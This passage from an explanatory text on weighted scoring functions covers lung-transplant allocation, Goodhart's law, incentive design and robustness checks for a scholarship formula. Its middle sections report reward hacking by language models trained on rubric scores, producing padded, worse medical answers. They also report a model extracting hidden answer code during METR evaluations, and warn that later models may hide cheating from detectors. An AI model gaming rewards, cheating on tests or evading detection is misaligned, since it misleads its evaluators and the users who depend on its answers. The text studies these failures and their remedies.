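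In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that allocation out of sequence had risen since the lung score began. An HRSA representative told the lung committee on 17 November that about 15 percent of lungs had been allocated out of sequence in 2024. According to the summary by OPTN (2025), the representative also said that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation more, but not in the West. If that comparison is sound, it is stronger evidence against the score than the national rise, because a general decline in compliance should have affected every region.

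The score could plausibly have caused the problem. Without a fixed circle, the patients at the top of a list may be at many different hospitals, which all have to consider the offer. One committee member explained that each hospital has an hour to answer the first notification, followed by 30 minutes for each patient. Working through 20 patients could therefore take 11 hours. But the member added that it would take just as long if the hospitals were close together, which is a reason to doubt that favouring nearby patients would help much.

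The committee simulated three new efficiency scales with different weights. Under all three, the typical lung travelled about 100 nautical miles less. The table shows the weight the committee considered for each scale. Under the existing rules, the first 25 patients on a typical list came from 16 hospitals.

| Efficiency scale | Weight | Hospitals among the first 25 patients | Simulated effect on patients |
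|---|---|---|---|
| Points fall to 50% between 400 and 1,000 miles | 18% | 14 | Waiting-list deaths about stable |
| Points fall to 25% between 400 and 1,000 miles | 15% | 14 | A slight rise in deaths, within the margin of error; least harm to children |
| Full points up to 100 miles, then a fall to 25% between 400 and 1,000 miles | 10% | 15 | Deaths begin to rise |

Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring it. Lyu then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine picked the 15 percent weight with the scale in the middle row, and three abstained. On 20 November, the board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase in the weight from 10 to 15 percent (OPTN, 2025).

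### What the five points changed

The board took the extra five points proportionally from the rest of the score. The other parts had added up to 90 points and now had to add up to 85, so each shrank by a factor of 85/90. Waiting-list survival, post-transplant survival and patient access each fell from 25 to 23.6, and biology fell from 15 to 14.2. If the ratings stay fixed, a patient's new total is

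(85/90) × other points + (15/10) × efficiency points

This is enough to reverse the order of two patients.

| Patient | Other points | Efficiency points | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 2 | 42 | 40.8 |
| Y | 37 | 4.5 | 41.5 | 41.7 |

X leads by half a point under the old weights and trails by almost a point under the new ones. Previously, a one-point lead on the other criteria made up for a deficit of one efficiency point. Now a patient needs a lead of about 1.59 points in the old units, because 1.5 divided by 85/90 is 1.59. Describing the change as a move of five points out of a hundred understates it, because being close to the donor became 59 percent more valuable relative to everything else.

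The network also changed the ratings, replacing its two efficiency scales, one for travel costs and one for other practical matters, with a single scale based on distance. Lyu said that under the old rules everyone within 1,000 nautical miles got about 70 percent of the efficiency points. If the new scale is the one in the middle row, which the committee chose as its fallback, a patient 1,000 miles away gets 25 percent.

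Suppose a patient next to the donor hospital gets full points under either system. Under the old system, that patient scored about 3 points more than one 1,000 miles away, 10 against 7. The new weight alone would have widened the gap to 4.5 points, but with the new scale it is 11.25, or 15 against 3.75. The distant patient now needs a lead of about 12 points on the other criteria, measured in their old units, to make up for the distance, instead of 3. That is more than the old maximums for blood type and height combined. The new scale therefore contributed more to the change than the new weight did. Lyu had worried that steeper scales could push the system back towards the old circles.

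### What the officials and the committee disagreed about

HRSA mainly argued that the network has to allocate organs by its own rules. A representative told the committee that the change was necessary to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act, and that the network could adjust the score to meet other needs once people were following it. The agency also worried about legal costs, which were taking money away from patients. Its point about fairness was reasonable, because a carefully weighted score does little for a patient if the people placing organs ignore it.

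The committee was more concerned about deaths. Hartwig had said that the committee would not endorse any policy that increased deaths on the waiting list. One person at the 13 November meeting thought that even a large increase in the efficiency weight would add "only" two deaths for every 100 years that patients spent waiting. HRSA's representative regarded such estimates as partly speculative, because they were small and came from 2024, when many lungs were allocated out of sequence.

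The uncertainty also weakened the agency's case. The researchers did not think they could model compliance, so nobody had simulated whether the change would improve it. They used the number of hospitals near the top of the list as a proxy for how complicated an allocation would be. The board therefore had estimates of the effects on travel and deaths, but none of the effect on compliance, which was its main reason for acting. The board also knew that allocation out of sequence had recently fallen, especially for lungs, and was approaching its level before the score began. Board members discussed whether the decline was temporary and had happened because people knew officials were watching.

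HRSA suggested checking the results after about two months and correcting any harm. SRTR's representative warned that this might not work. Deaths on the waiting list are uncommon, so a real increase could be too small to detect in two months. Patients might also survive the longer wait but be much sicker by the time of surgery, which a count of waiting-list deaths would not show.

Taking the five points proportionally from the other criteria preserved their relative weights, but it didn't affect all patients equally. Short patients already had lower transplant rates, and in the simulations they remained particularly sensitive to the change. SRTR's representative noted that this mostly affects women, and that a short patient with type O blood faces both disadvantages. The board could have taken the points from one part of the score instead. One person at the meetings suggested post-transplant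 survival, reasoning that reducing its weight would probably not increase deaths before surgery.

Sinha suggested taking all five points from the 20 given to children, and claimed that children would still outrank any adult. That doesn't follow, because the points for waiting-list survival alone could separate two patients by more than 15. But he is right that whoever raises one weight also has to decide which patients get fewer points as a result.

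### The public comments and the unfinished decision

The new weights and scale took effect in May 2026, about six months after the emergency vote. OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* gives their purpose as shortening travel, simplifying logistics and improving compliance. The network had acknowledged that the change would not completely eliminate out-of-sequence allocation. It asked for public comments from 20 May to 3 July, according to the May meeting summary by OPTN (2026).

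Patient groups had already objected. In a letter of 24 February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other organisations complained about the lack of public consultation and claimed that the change would increase deaths, particularly among patients who are hard to match. The simulations give some support to this claim, although the rise in deaths for the committee's fallback option was within the margin of error. The organisations also claimed that allocation out of sequence had largely resolved itself. The board's summary partly supports this, but a falling rate does not mean that the problem is resolved.

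Most of the available consultation comments oppose the change. The directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that it could mean fewer offers for older patients with scarred lungs, who already score lower on predicted survival. They noted that hospitals that don't want to travel can already filter out distant offers. They also wrote that the board had taken all five points from medical urgency, but only 1.4 of them came from waiting-list survival. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs, agreed that allocation out of sequence deserved attention but questioned why the board had departed from the committee's recommendation.

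The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also opposed the change. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, the society argued that there was too little evidence for either the problem or the remedy, and that the new score could worsen access for type O and highly sensitized patients. The foundation had helped nearly 350 people submit comments by offering a letter that took a minute to send. That count reflects the campaign's reach but adds little evidence about what the change will do.

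The figures that could help settle the matter were not yet easy to get. In June 2026, a board member asked for a public display of out-of-sequence allocation by organ, partly to judge the lung decision, and HRSA's Sarah Laskey replied that the agency was still developing it, according to OPTN (2026). Even good figures will be hard to interpret, because compliance was improving before the new score took effect and the network is also working on other remedies. The board's August agenda, from OPTN (2026), included a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, with public comment planned for September.

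It is unclear whether, by early October 2026, the board had voted to keep the lung change. Its emergency resolution expires twelve months after it takes effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. The deadline is May 2027 if the twelve months began when patients' scores changed, or 20 November 2026 if they began when the board voted for the emergency resolution.

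## What goes wrong when the function is optimised and people respond

A formula can describe typical applicants well and still lead to bad choices, because its errors are concentrated among the highest scores. This can happen even if no applicant knows about the formula. Applicants who know what earns points may also change what they do, and the measures then no longer mean what they meant when the designers chose them.

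### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. They often occur together, but each leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

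| Variant | Example at the foundation | Sign that it is happening | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | Some students with top marks had an unusually good exam day | Winners do worse when tested again | More measurements, or better ones |
| Extremal: the top scores lie outside the range where anyone checked the proxy | A forecast of graduation worked for marks of 50 to 90, but every winner has 98 or more | The forecast fails for winners and holds for everyone else | Checking the top scores separately, or capping them |
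| Causal: the institution acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal | The foundation pays for exam coaching, and marks rise without much learning | Marks rise, but results on an uncoached test do not | Judging by an outcome that coaching cannot raise directly |
| Adversarial: other people change the measure for their own ends | Parents delay a bonus until after the deadline | Reported incomes dip in the year that counts | Records from several years, and random checks |

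The usual example of the adversarial variant, which may be a legend, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The regressional variant is harder to avoid because every imperfect measure produces it.

### How selection magnifies an error

Suppose that merit and a proxy for it both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Merit then equals ρ times the proxy plus a remainder unrelated to the proxy. Choosing people by the proxy leaves that remainder at zero on average, so the average merit of the winners is

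ρ × φ(z)/q

where q is the share of applicants who win, z is the proxy score at the cutoff, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. The fraction φ(z)/q is the winners' average on the proxy. For the top hundredth, z is 2.33 and the average is 2.67.

The same formula applies to a criterion that the designers left out. In the table, the proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with merit and −0.5 with the omitted criterion.

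| Share chosen | Average proxy score | Average merit | Average on the omitted criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.48 | −0.40 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 1.05 | −0.88 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 1.60 | −1.33 |

The proxy is still well worth using, because applicants chosen at random would average 0 for merit. But the gap between the winners' average score and their average merit grows from 0.32 to 1.07 as competition increases. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which illustrates the problem with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone, says this variant seems the easiest to beat because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Shrinking every score towards the average, as in the earlier example of a need score of 90, does correct the forecast, but it leaves the same people at the top. Choosing better people requires a better proxy or knowledge of whose scores are less reliable.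 With a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and merit, the top hundredth would average 2.13 for merit.

The omitted criterion might be caring for a relative, if students who do a lot of it tend to get lower marks. A very selective award based on marks would then go to students who do far less caring than the average applicant, even though nobody at the foundation has anything against carers. Whether that makes selection harmful depends on how much caring is worth. If a point of caring is worth a point on the proxy, the top hundredth still has a higher total than the top half, 1.33 compared with 0.40. Harder selection does damage if a point of caring is worth more than two points on the proxy, or if each further point of caring lost matters more than the last. The foundation can check for a gap by comparing winners with the whole pool on things that earn no points. If the gap matters, it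 can start to score caring or set a minimum for the winners as a group.

Assuming that errors are normally distributed may understate the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that such errors produce only a weak form of the law. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in merit, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. If a clerk enters a family's income as $4,000 instead of $40,000, that family moves to the top of the list for need, and an award with few recipients might go mostly to families whose incomes were mistyped. Checking the highest scores against the original documents will reveal these errors, and it takes little time because there are few scores to check.

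### The theorem on omitted attributes

Choosing among existing people can go only so far wrong. An optimiser that can change the world may do much more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented in 2020, prove a theorem about a robot that works for a person under these assumptions:

- The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
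- Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
- The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes.
- The robot keeps going until its objective is as high as possible, or rises without limit.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

If the robot settles, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes. That would raise the objective, so the robot would not have settled yet.

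That may be tolerable if the lowest level is not too bad. The main theorem therefore adds a condition, roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or unacceptable. (Formally, the feasible states that meet any given standard form a compact set.) Among the feasible states that meet a given standard, however low, one gives the robot its highest score. From there, the robot can still raise its score by taking more from an omitted attribute, provided that attribute can fall far enough. So the state with the highest possible score falls below the standard, and the robot ends up there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

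One example of the model is a system that recommends articles or videos. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement, these rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total falls to about 14.1.

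An allocation with a fixed supply may not meet the theorem's assumptions. The foundation has two scholarships and a finite list of applicants, so the winners can't do less caring than the two applicants who do the least. The program also can't turn caring into marks. It can only replace one applicant with another, and there may be nobody with slightly better marks who does slightly less caring. If applicants with better marks also tended to do more caring, choosing by marks would favour carers. The theorem is more relevant to the applicants, who can move time from activities that earn nothing to activities that earn points, year after year.

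Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. One is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitably written objective is a real gain. Another is for the person to revise the objective frequently, each time including the attributes on which a little more effort would currently do the most good. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast for the revisions. The foundation could imitate the first remedy by requiring that winners do, on average, at least as much caring as the pool. But it can do this only for omissions it has noticed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

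*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that can't cover everything the parties care about, a difficulty economists already know. The comparison supports revising the function over trying to list every attribute at the start.

### Reward hacking

Computer scientists call it reward hacking when a program raises its score in a way that makes the real result worse. People do it too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

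Their formal definition compares two objectives, J₁ and J₂. The pair is hackable if there are two courses of action, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that a change from one to the other looks like an improvement under one objective and a loss under the other. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is safe in this sense, because no set of rooms with a higher reward is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, since cleaning the attic then beats cleaning both other rooms. Leaving something out is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when by looking at the list.

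The foundation's equal-weight sum is hackable by this definition. It ranks C above B, while the formula that fits the foundation's purpose, half the achievement score plus gain × need/100, ranks B above C. Almost any simplification would also be hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a program may choose any course of action, including random mixtures, a pair of objectives is unhackable only if the two rank everything identically or one of them is constant.

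Because nearly everything fails that test, it is of limited use to a designer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true objective under some reference policy, such as current practice, is hackable if optimising it produces a worse result on that objective than the reference policy does. The foundation can make the same comparison. By its purpose formula, the equal-weight winners, C and D, are worth 154 together. If the trustees would otherwise have picked A and C, worth 128, the simple sum is a clear improvement despite its faults. If they would have picked B and D, worth 156, the sum does slightly worse than using no formula.

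### Language models trained on composite scores

Developers now train language models to maximise something very like a composite score. For each prompt, a rubric lists criteria and their weights. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. It optimises the score far more persistently than any scholarship applicant could, so it is a severe test of a weighted sum.

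*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions. Its coverage score, based on the same kind of rubric used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score, based on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including that the referral should not be buried in text.

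The researchers attribute this to compensation, meaning that points gained on one item can offset points lost on another. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn similar points, and the reminder is much easier to produce. Edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 cases had already shown this incentive. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase produced. A designer can run the same check on made-up applications before real ones arrive.

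The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each of which counts only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall judgment | 34.9 | 36.7 |
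| Rewritten groups, with conditions that void a group | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Limiting compensation improved appropriateness but adjusting the weights did not, which is good evidence that the choice of aggregation rule matters in practice. But grouping the criteria recovered only about a third of the loss, and every reward in the table left the model well below its untrained score for appropriateness. A model trained on the dataset's example answers, without any reward, reached 66.3. A language model, not a doctor, scored all the answers. The weighted sum improved appropriateness in creative and other writing by 16 points, so the harm was not universal.

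Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute more of the problem to what rubrics leave out. They first separated these omissions from the judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger judges whether the model deserved credit for the criteria it had newly been marked as meeting. The share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with a strong one.

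Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that on 78.4 percent of prompts, judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model even to the one trained with the strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Better measurement of the listed criteria therefore does not make up for missing ones. The two explanations are compatible, because padding an answer raised its weighted sum and nothing in the rubric penalised it.

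The clearest warning sign comes from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which a stronger judge graded the same answers as the training judge every 20 training steps. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. A constant bias in either judge could not have made the scores move in opposite directions. An allocator could run a similar check by occasionally having outsiders assess the winners, without changing anyone's award. If scores rise year after year while that assessment falls, people are probably just getting better at satisfying the formula.

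Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random set of criteria at each step, so that no single trick always works. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. In medicine, though, the peak scores hardly differed, so stopping training at the right moment would have worked about as well. A scholarship foundation could hardly tell a poor applicant that financial need had been left out at random this year, but it could vary the essay question or choose at random which documents to check.

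Another approach is to stop extras from making up for an essential failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This works much like the pass marks described earlier.

### When a candidate attacks the test

In June 2026, a dispute about what counts as success made an estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost useless. The estimate came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

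| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding doubtful attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, even though exclusion might seem the neutral choice. A foundation that discovers ghostwritten essays must likewise choose whether to score them zero, treat their scores as missing or let the marks stand, and it should choose before it knows who submitted them.

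Detected cheating may fall because cheating has become harder to detect. METR saw fairly overt cheating, and warns that later models that misbehave less visibly may have learned to evade detection. Applicants may likewise learn to evade an allocator's usual checks, so random checks by a method they can't anticipate are better evidence of whether cheating has declined than a falling fraud count.

### Effort that earns nothing

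Human candidates can also respond honestly in ways that defeat the function's purpose. The standard model, from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, describes a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It is an example of a principal–agent problem, in which one person designs incentives for another whose actions are hard to observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats specifying rewards for AI systems as a closely related problem.

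Suppose the employer can measure task 1, with some noise, but not task 2, and the worker does some of each without a bonus. The best bonus per unit of measured performance on task 1 is

b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one makes the other more tiring. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the performance measure. The best bonus is smaller when the measure is noisier, because the bonus then exposes the worker to more luck. A larger C₁₂ lowers the numerator, because a bonus for one task then draws more effort away from the other. If both tasks use up the same hours and are equally valuable, the numerator is zero and so is the best bonus.

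In an award, the bonus corresponds to how much an extra point improves an applicant's chances. Say the foundation values a student's week at the square root of her hours of schoolwork plus the square root of her hours caring for a relative. If she spends ten hours on each, her week is worth 2√10, or 6.32. A scholarship based on marks leads her to spend 22 hours on schoolwork and 2 on caring, which is worth √22 + √2, or 6.10. She works four hours more and her marks improve, but the foundation values her week less.

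The foundation might notice this if marks rise from one year to the next while an anonymous survey shows applicants spending less time caring. It can try to measure caring, give marks less weight, or stop counting marks above a certain level. Giving marks less weight also makes the selection less accurate, so the right reduction depends on how much applicants change their behaviour. If most of them choose their hours without thinking about the scholarship, accuracy matters more.

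### Scores that encourage improvement

People may respond to a score in the way its designer hoped, for example by studying harder to win a scholarship. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a score can encourage this kind of effort instead of gaming. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among activities, and each activity raises one or more of the features that the evaluator sees. The evaluator can induce a given pattern of effort unless the person could replace some of it with a smaller amount of other effort and do at least as well on every feature.

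Suppose a school scores students on an exam and on coursework, and an hour of each activity adds these points.

| Activity | Exam | Coursework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Memorising past papers | 3 | 0 |
| Copying coursework | 0 | 3 |

If only coursework counts, students copy. If the two measures count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of anything else earns 3, so students study, and they keep studying as long as neither measure has more than twice the weight of the other. But if an hour of studying added only 1 point to each measure, a student could spend half an hour memorising and half an hour copying, and gain 1.5 on both. No weights would then make studying worthwhile. The school would have to change the measures, perhaps by supervising the coursework so that copying is no longer worthwhile.

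Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any reasonable scoring mechanism can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can do it. This helps anyone who has to publish the rule, but the result covers only one person whose options the designer knows. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes an extension to many people who convert effort into results at different rates, where nonlinear scores can do better. Scoring people repeatedly also has an advantage. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes work by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming has to start again each time, which lets the designer encourage a wider range of useful behaviour. A record over several years could therefore be better than one year's marks for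 this reason as well as for being less noisy.

In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the cutoff choose manipulation, which is easier but may fail, over improvement, which is harder but certain to work. Moving the cutoff changes who faces that choice, but whether people improve at all depends on how difficult and effective the two options are. The usual sign of manipulation is an unexpectedly large number of applicants just above the cutoff, although honest students who aim for the cutoff can produce the same pattern. Checking a sample of those applicants will help to tell the difference. Free tutoring may do more good than a higher cutoff.

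### Weights that allow for manipulation

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a way to set weights that allows for gaming. In a large field experiment in Kenya, a smartphone app paid people according to what an algorithm inferred from their phone use. The researchers estimated how hard it was for people to change different behaviours, then chose weights meant to predict well after people had responded. When people knew the rule, these weights outperformed those from standard machine learning. An institution may therefore not have to keep its formula secret, though habits of phone use are easier to change in a few weeks than a school record.

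Measures that some people can change much more easily than others should get less weight than their accuracy on old data suggests. Suppose a measure has weight w, and changing it by d takes a person effort cd²/2, in the same units as the score. The change adds wd to the person's score, so the best choice is d = w/c, which raises the score by w²/c. If c were the same for everyone, every score would rise equally and the ranking would not change. But with a weight of 2, someone with c = 1 gains 4 points and someone with c = 4 gains 1. Halving the weight cuts this unfair advantage from 3 points to 0.75, while the honest differences between people shrink only by half.

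Canada's Express Entry system ranks people who apply for permanent residence as skilled workers by a score out of 1,200. A qualifying job offer used to add 50 points, or 200 for some senior managers. On 25 March 2025 the immigration department removed these points, which reduced the weight on job offers to zero. The department said this would reduce fraud, because the points gave candidates an incentive to buy the labour market assessments that employers obtain to support a job offer.

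The decision is understandable, since a forged or purchased offer is valuable to the buyer if it earns more points than years of language study, yet it is no evidence that the buyer will find work. However, people with genuine offers lost their points as well, so the score now contains less information about who has a job waiting. The announcement is evidence that officials feared fraud, but it doesn't establish how many offers were false. The department could have taken the less drastic step of checking after arrival whether people worked for the employers who had sponsored them. If many did not, it would have had a direct sign of abuse, but only after granting permanent residence.

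### When awards shape later merit

How hard candidates try also depends on how much they think they would gain from being selected. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a contest between two groups of equal ability, in which members of one group expect to gain less, for instance because they expect discrimination to lower their pay after graduation. Each candidate chooses how much effort to make, and the institution selects purely by the resulting score.

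Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and candidates differ in merit only through effort. The value people place on winning is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first group and from 0 to 0.8 in the second. When the pool is very large, everyone needs about the same score to win, so people take part only if they value winning more than the effort that score requires. If a fifth of all candidates can win, the cutoff is about 0.71, and 29 percent of the first group win compared with 11 percent of the second. The second group values winning only 20 percent less on average, but the first group wins more than twice as often, even though the selection treats both identically. If two-fifths can win, the rates are 47 and 33 percent.

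An audit for bias in the scores would find nothing wrong here, because the winners did achieve more. Evidence of the problem would have to come from people's expectations, or from who prepares and applies. Celis and colleagues compare two remedies: offering more places, and narrowing the gap in what people expect from a place. Their model covers a single round, which they describe as one stage of a longer cycle.

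*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models the cycle over generations. Two equal groups start out identical, each with people of high and low type. A college admits high types first and treats the groups alike. Attending makes a person more likely to be a high type afterwards. The population then reproduces itself and the process repeats.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that gaps between the groups fade on average, but more slowly when the programme matters more to people's prospects. Suppose the college has places for a fifth of the population, and 90 percent of those who attend become high types. If 20 percent of those who don't attend also become high types, a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups shrinks on average to about 4 in the next generation. If only 5 percent of them do, it shrinks to about 8, and nearly 3 points remain after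 five generations.

New gaps keep appearing by chance. In the milder of the two settings, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8 points in a generation with 50 people in each group, and under 1 point with 5,000 in each. An institution that compares small groups each year may therefore see large gaps that its rule did not cause, and may see them disappear even though it did nothing.

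The outcome changes if members of the leading group help each other a little, through contacts or encouragement. If this makes everyone in that group 2 percentage points more likely to be a high type, the average gap no longer fades to zero but settles at about 3 points in the milder setting and about 8 when the college matters more. Whichever group happens to get ahead tends to stay ahead, even though every round of selection was fair by the paper's standard. The same pattern appeared in the paper's simulations with continuous merit scores. However, the model leaves out most of what makes real groups differ, and no one has shown that this mechanism explains any particular gap.

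An institution can look for the effect by comparing the later records of people who narrowly won and people who narrowly lost. They were almost equally good when they applied, so a difference between them later is probably due to the award. If the foundation's winners apply for a postgraduate scholarship five years later, part of their higher achievement score will be due to the first award. The trustees could subtract an estimate of that part, or judge applicants by what they did with the opportunities they had. Because the foundation awards only two scholarships a year, the trustees would have to pool records with other foundations to make the estimate.

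## Testing the function before handing over decisions

The foundation's trustees are choosing between two functions. One is the weighted sum with their swing weights of 0.5 for gain, 0.35 for need and 0.15 for achievement. The other is half the achievement score plus gain × need/100. Before a program applies either one to real applicants, the trustees should look for cases where it goes wrong, starting with tests that take an afternoon and ending with one that takes a whole round of awards.

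### Pairs of hard cases

The people who will answer for the awards should first judge pairs of imaginary applicants on their own, without seeing which applicant the function would choose. They learn most from pairs on which the two functions disagree, because any reasonable function gets the easy pairs right. One such pair is the earlier example of X, who has the better record, and Y, who would gain more, when neither has much need. The weighted sum ranks Y first, while the other formula ranks X first. A trustee who picks X here, but Y when both are very needy, should reject the weighted sum.

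Some pairs should differ in only one fact, because those pairs expose outright mistakes, such as the liver score's treatment of cancer. A pair that included the best pupil at a school with poor results might have exposed the fault in Britain's exam algorithm before any grades went out.

A few pairs should appear twice. If a trustee reverses 3 of 20 repeated answers, a function that matches 17 of 20 agrees with that trustee about as well as the trustee agrees with their own earlier answers.

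When the function and the trustees disagree, the test doesn't show which is wrong. The shelter director in Pittsburgh kept his own rule although it matched his answers less well. Imaginary applicants also have only the facts someone thought to write down, so the function can agree with the trustees on every pair and still be missing a criterion.

### How many awards depend on the weights

D and B won the scholarships under the swing weights, but B won only narrowly. If the trustees had given need 65 points in the swing exercise instead of 70, D would still have won, but A would have beaten B by a tenth of a point.

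Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, or SMAA, which Risto Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, makes this check systematic. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the candidates with each, and counts how often each candidate finishes in each place. With three criteria, it can draw the weights by cutting a line of length 1 at two random points and using the lengths of the three pieces. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) defines the place of candidate i under weights w as

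rank(i, w) = 1 + the number of candidates who score higher than i under w

The rank acceptability index of i for place r is the share of weightings that put i in that place. For two scholarships, the useful figure is the sum of i's indices for first and second place. The last column of the table uses only weightings that follow the trustees' order, giving gain at least as much weight as need, and need at least as much as achievement.

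| Applicant | Comes first, any weights | Wins a scholarship, any weights | Wins a scholarship, trustees' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 56% | 66% |
| B | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| C | 37% | 66% | 4% |
| D | 28% | 60% | 100% |

If the trustees are confident in the order of their weights, D's award is safe and needs no more discussion. C is almost ruled out. The second scholarship goes to A about twice as often as to B, although B wins it under the trustees' exact weights. They can still pick B, but they should have a reason for giving need that much weight.

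The 30 percent is a share of weightings, not B's chance of deserving the award. It depends on which weightings the trustees consider plausible and how likely each is to be drawn. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes the probability distribution over weightings an explicit input. C wins most often when all weights are allowed but hardly ever under the trustees' order, so a report that gave only the percentages would be nearly useless.

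A trustee who favours C can also work backwards from that choice to the weights that would support it. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains that the central weight vector is the average of all the weights that put a candidate first. For C, it is 48 percent achievement, 13 percent gain and 39 percent need. Anyone who wants C at the top should be ready to argue that gain deserves roughly an eighth of the weight.

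*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies SMAA to a ranking of countries, defines another measure, the pairwise winning index, as the probability that one candidate beats another. Under the trustees' order, A beats B in 67 percent of weightings. The computer can also draw the scores at random within their margins of error, so that the percentages reflect uncertainty in the scores as well as the weights.

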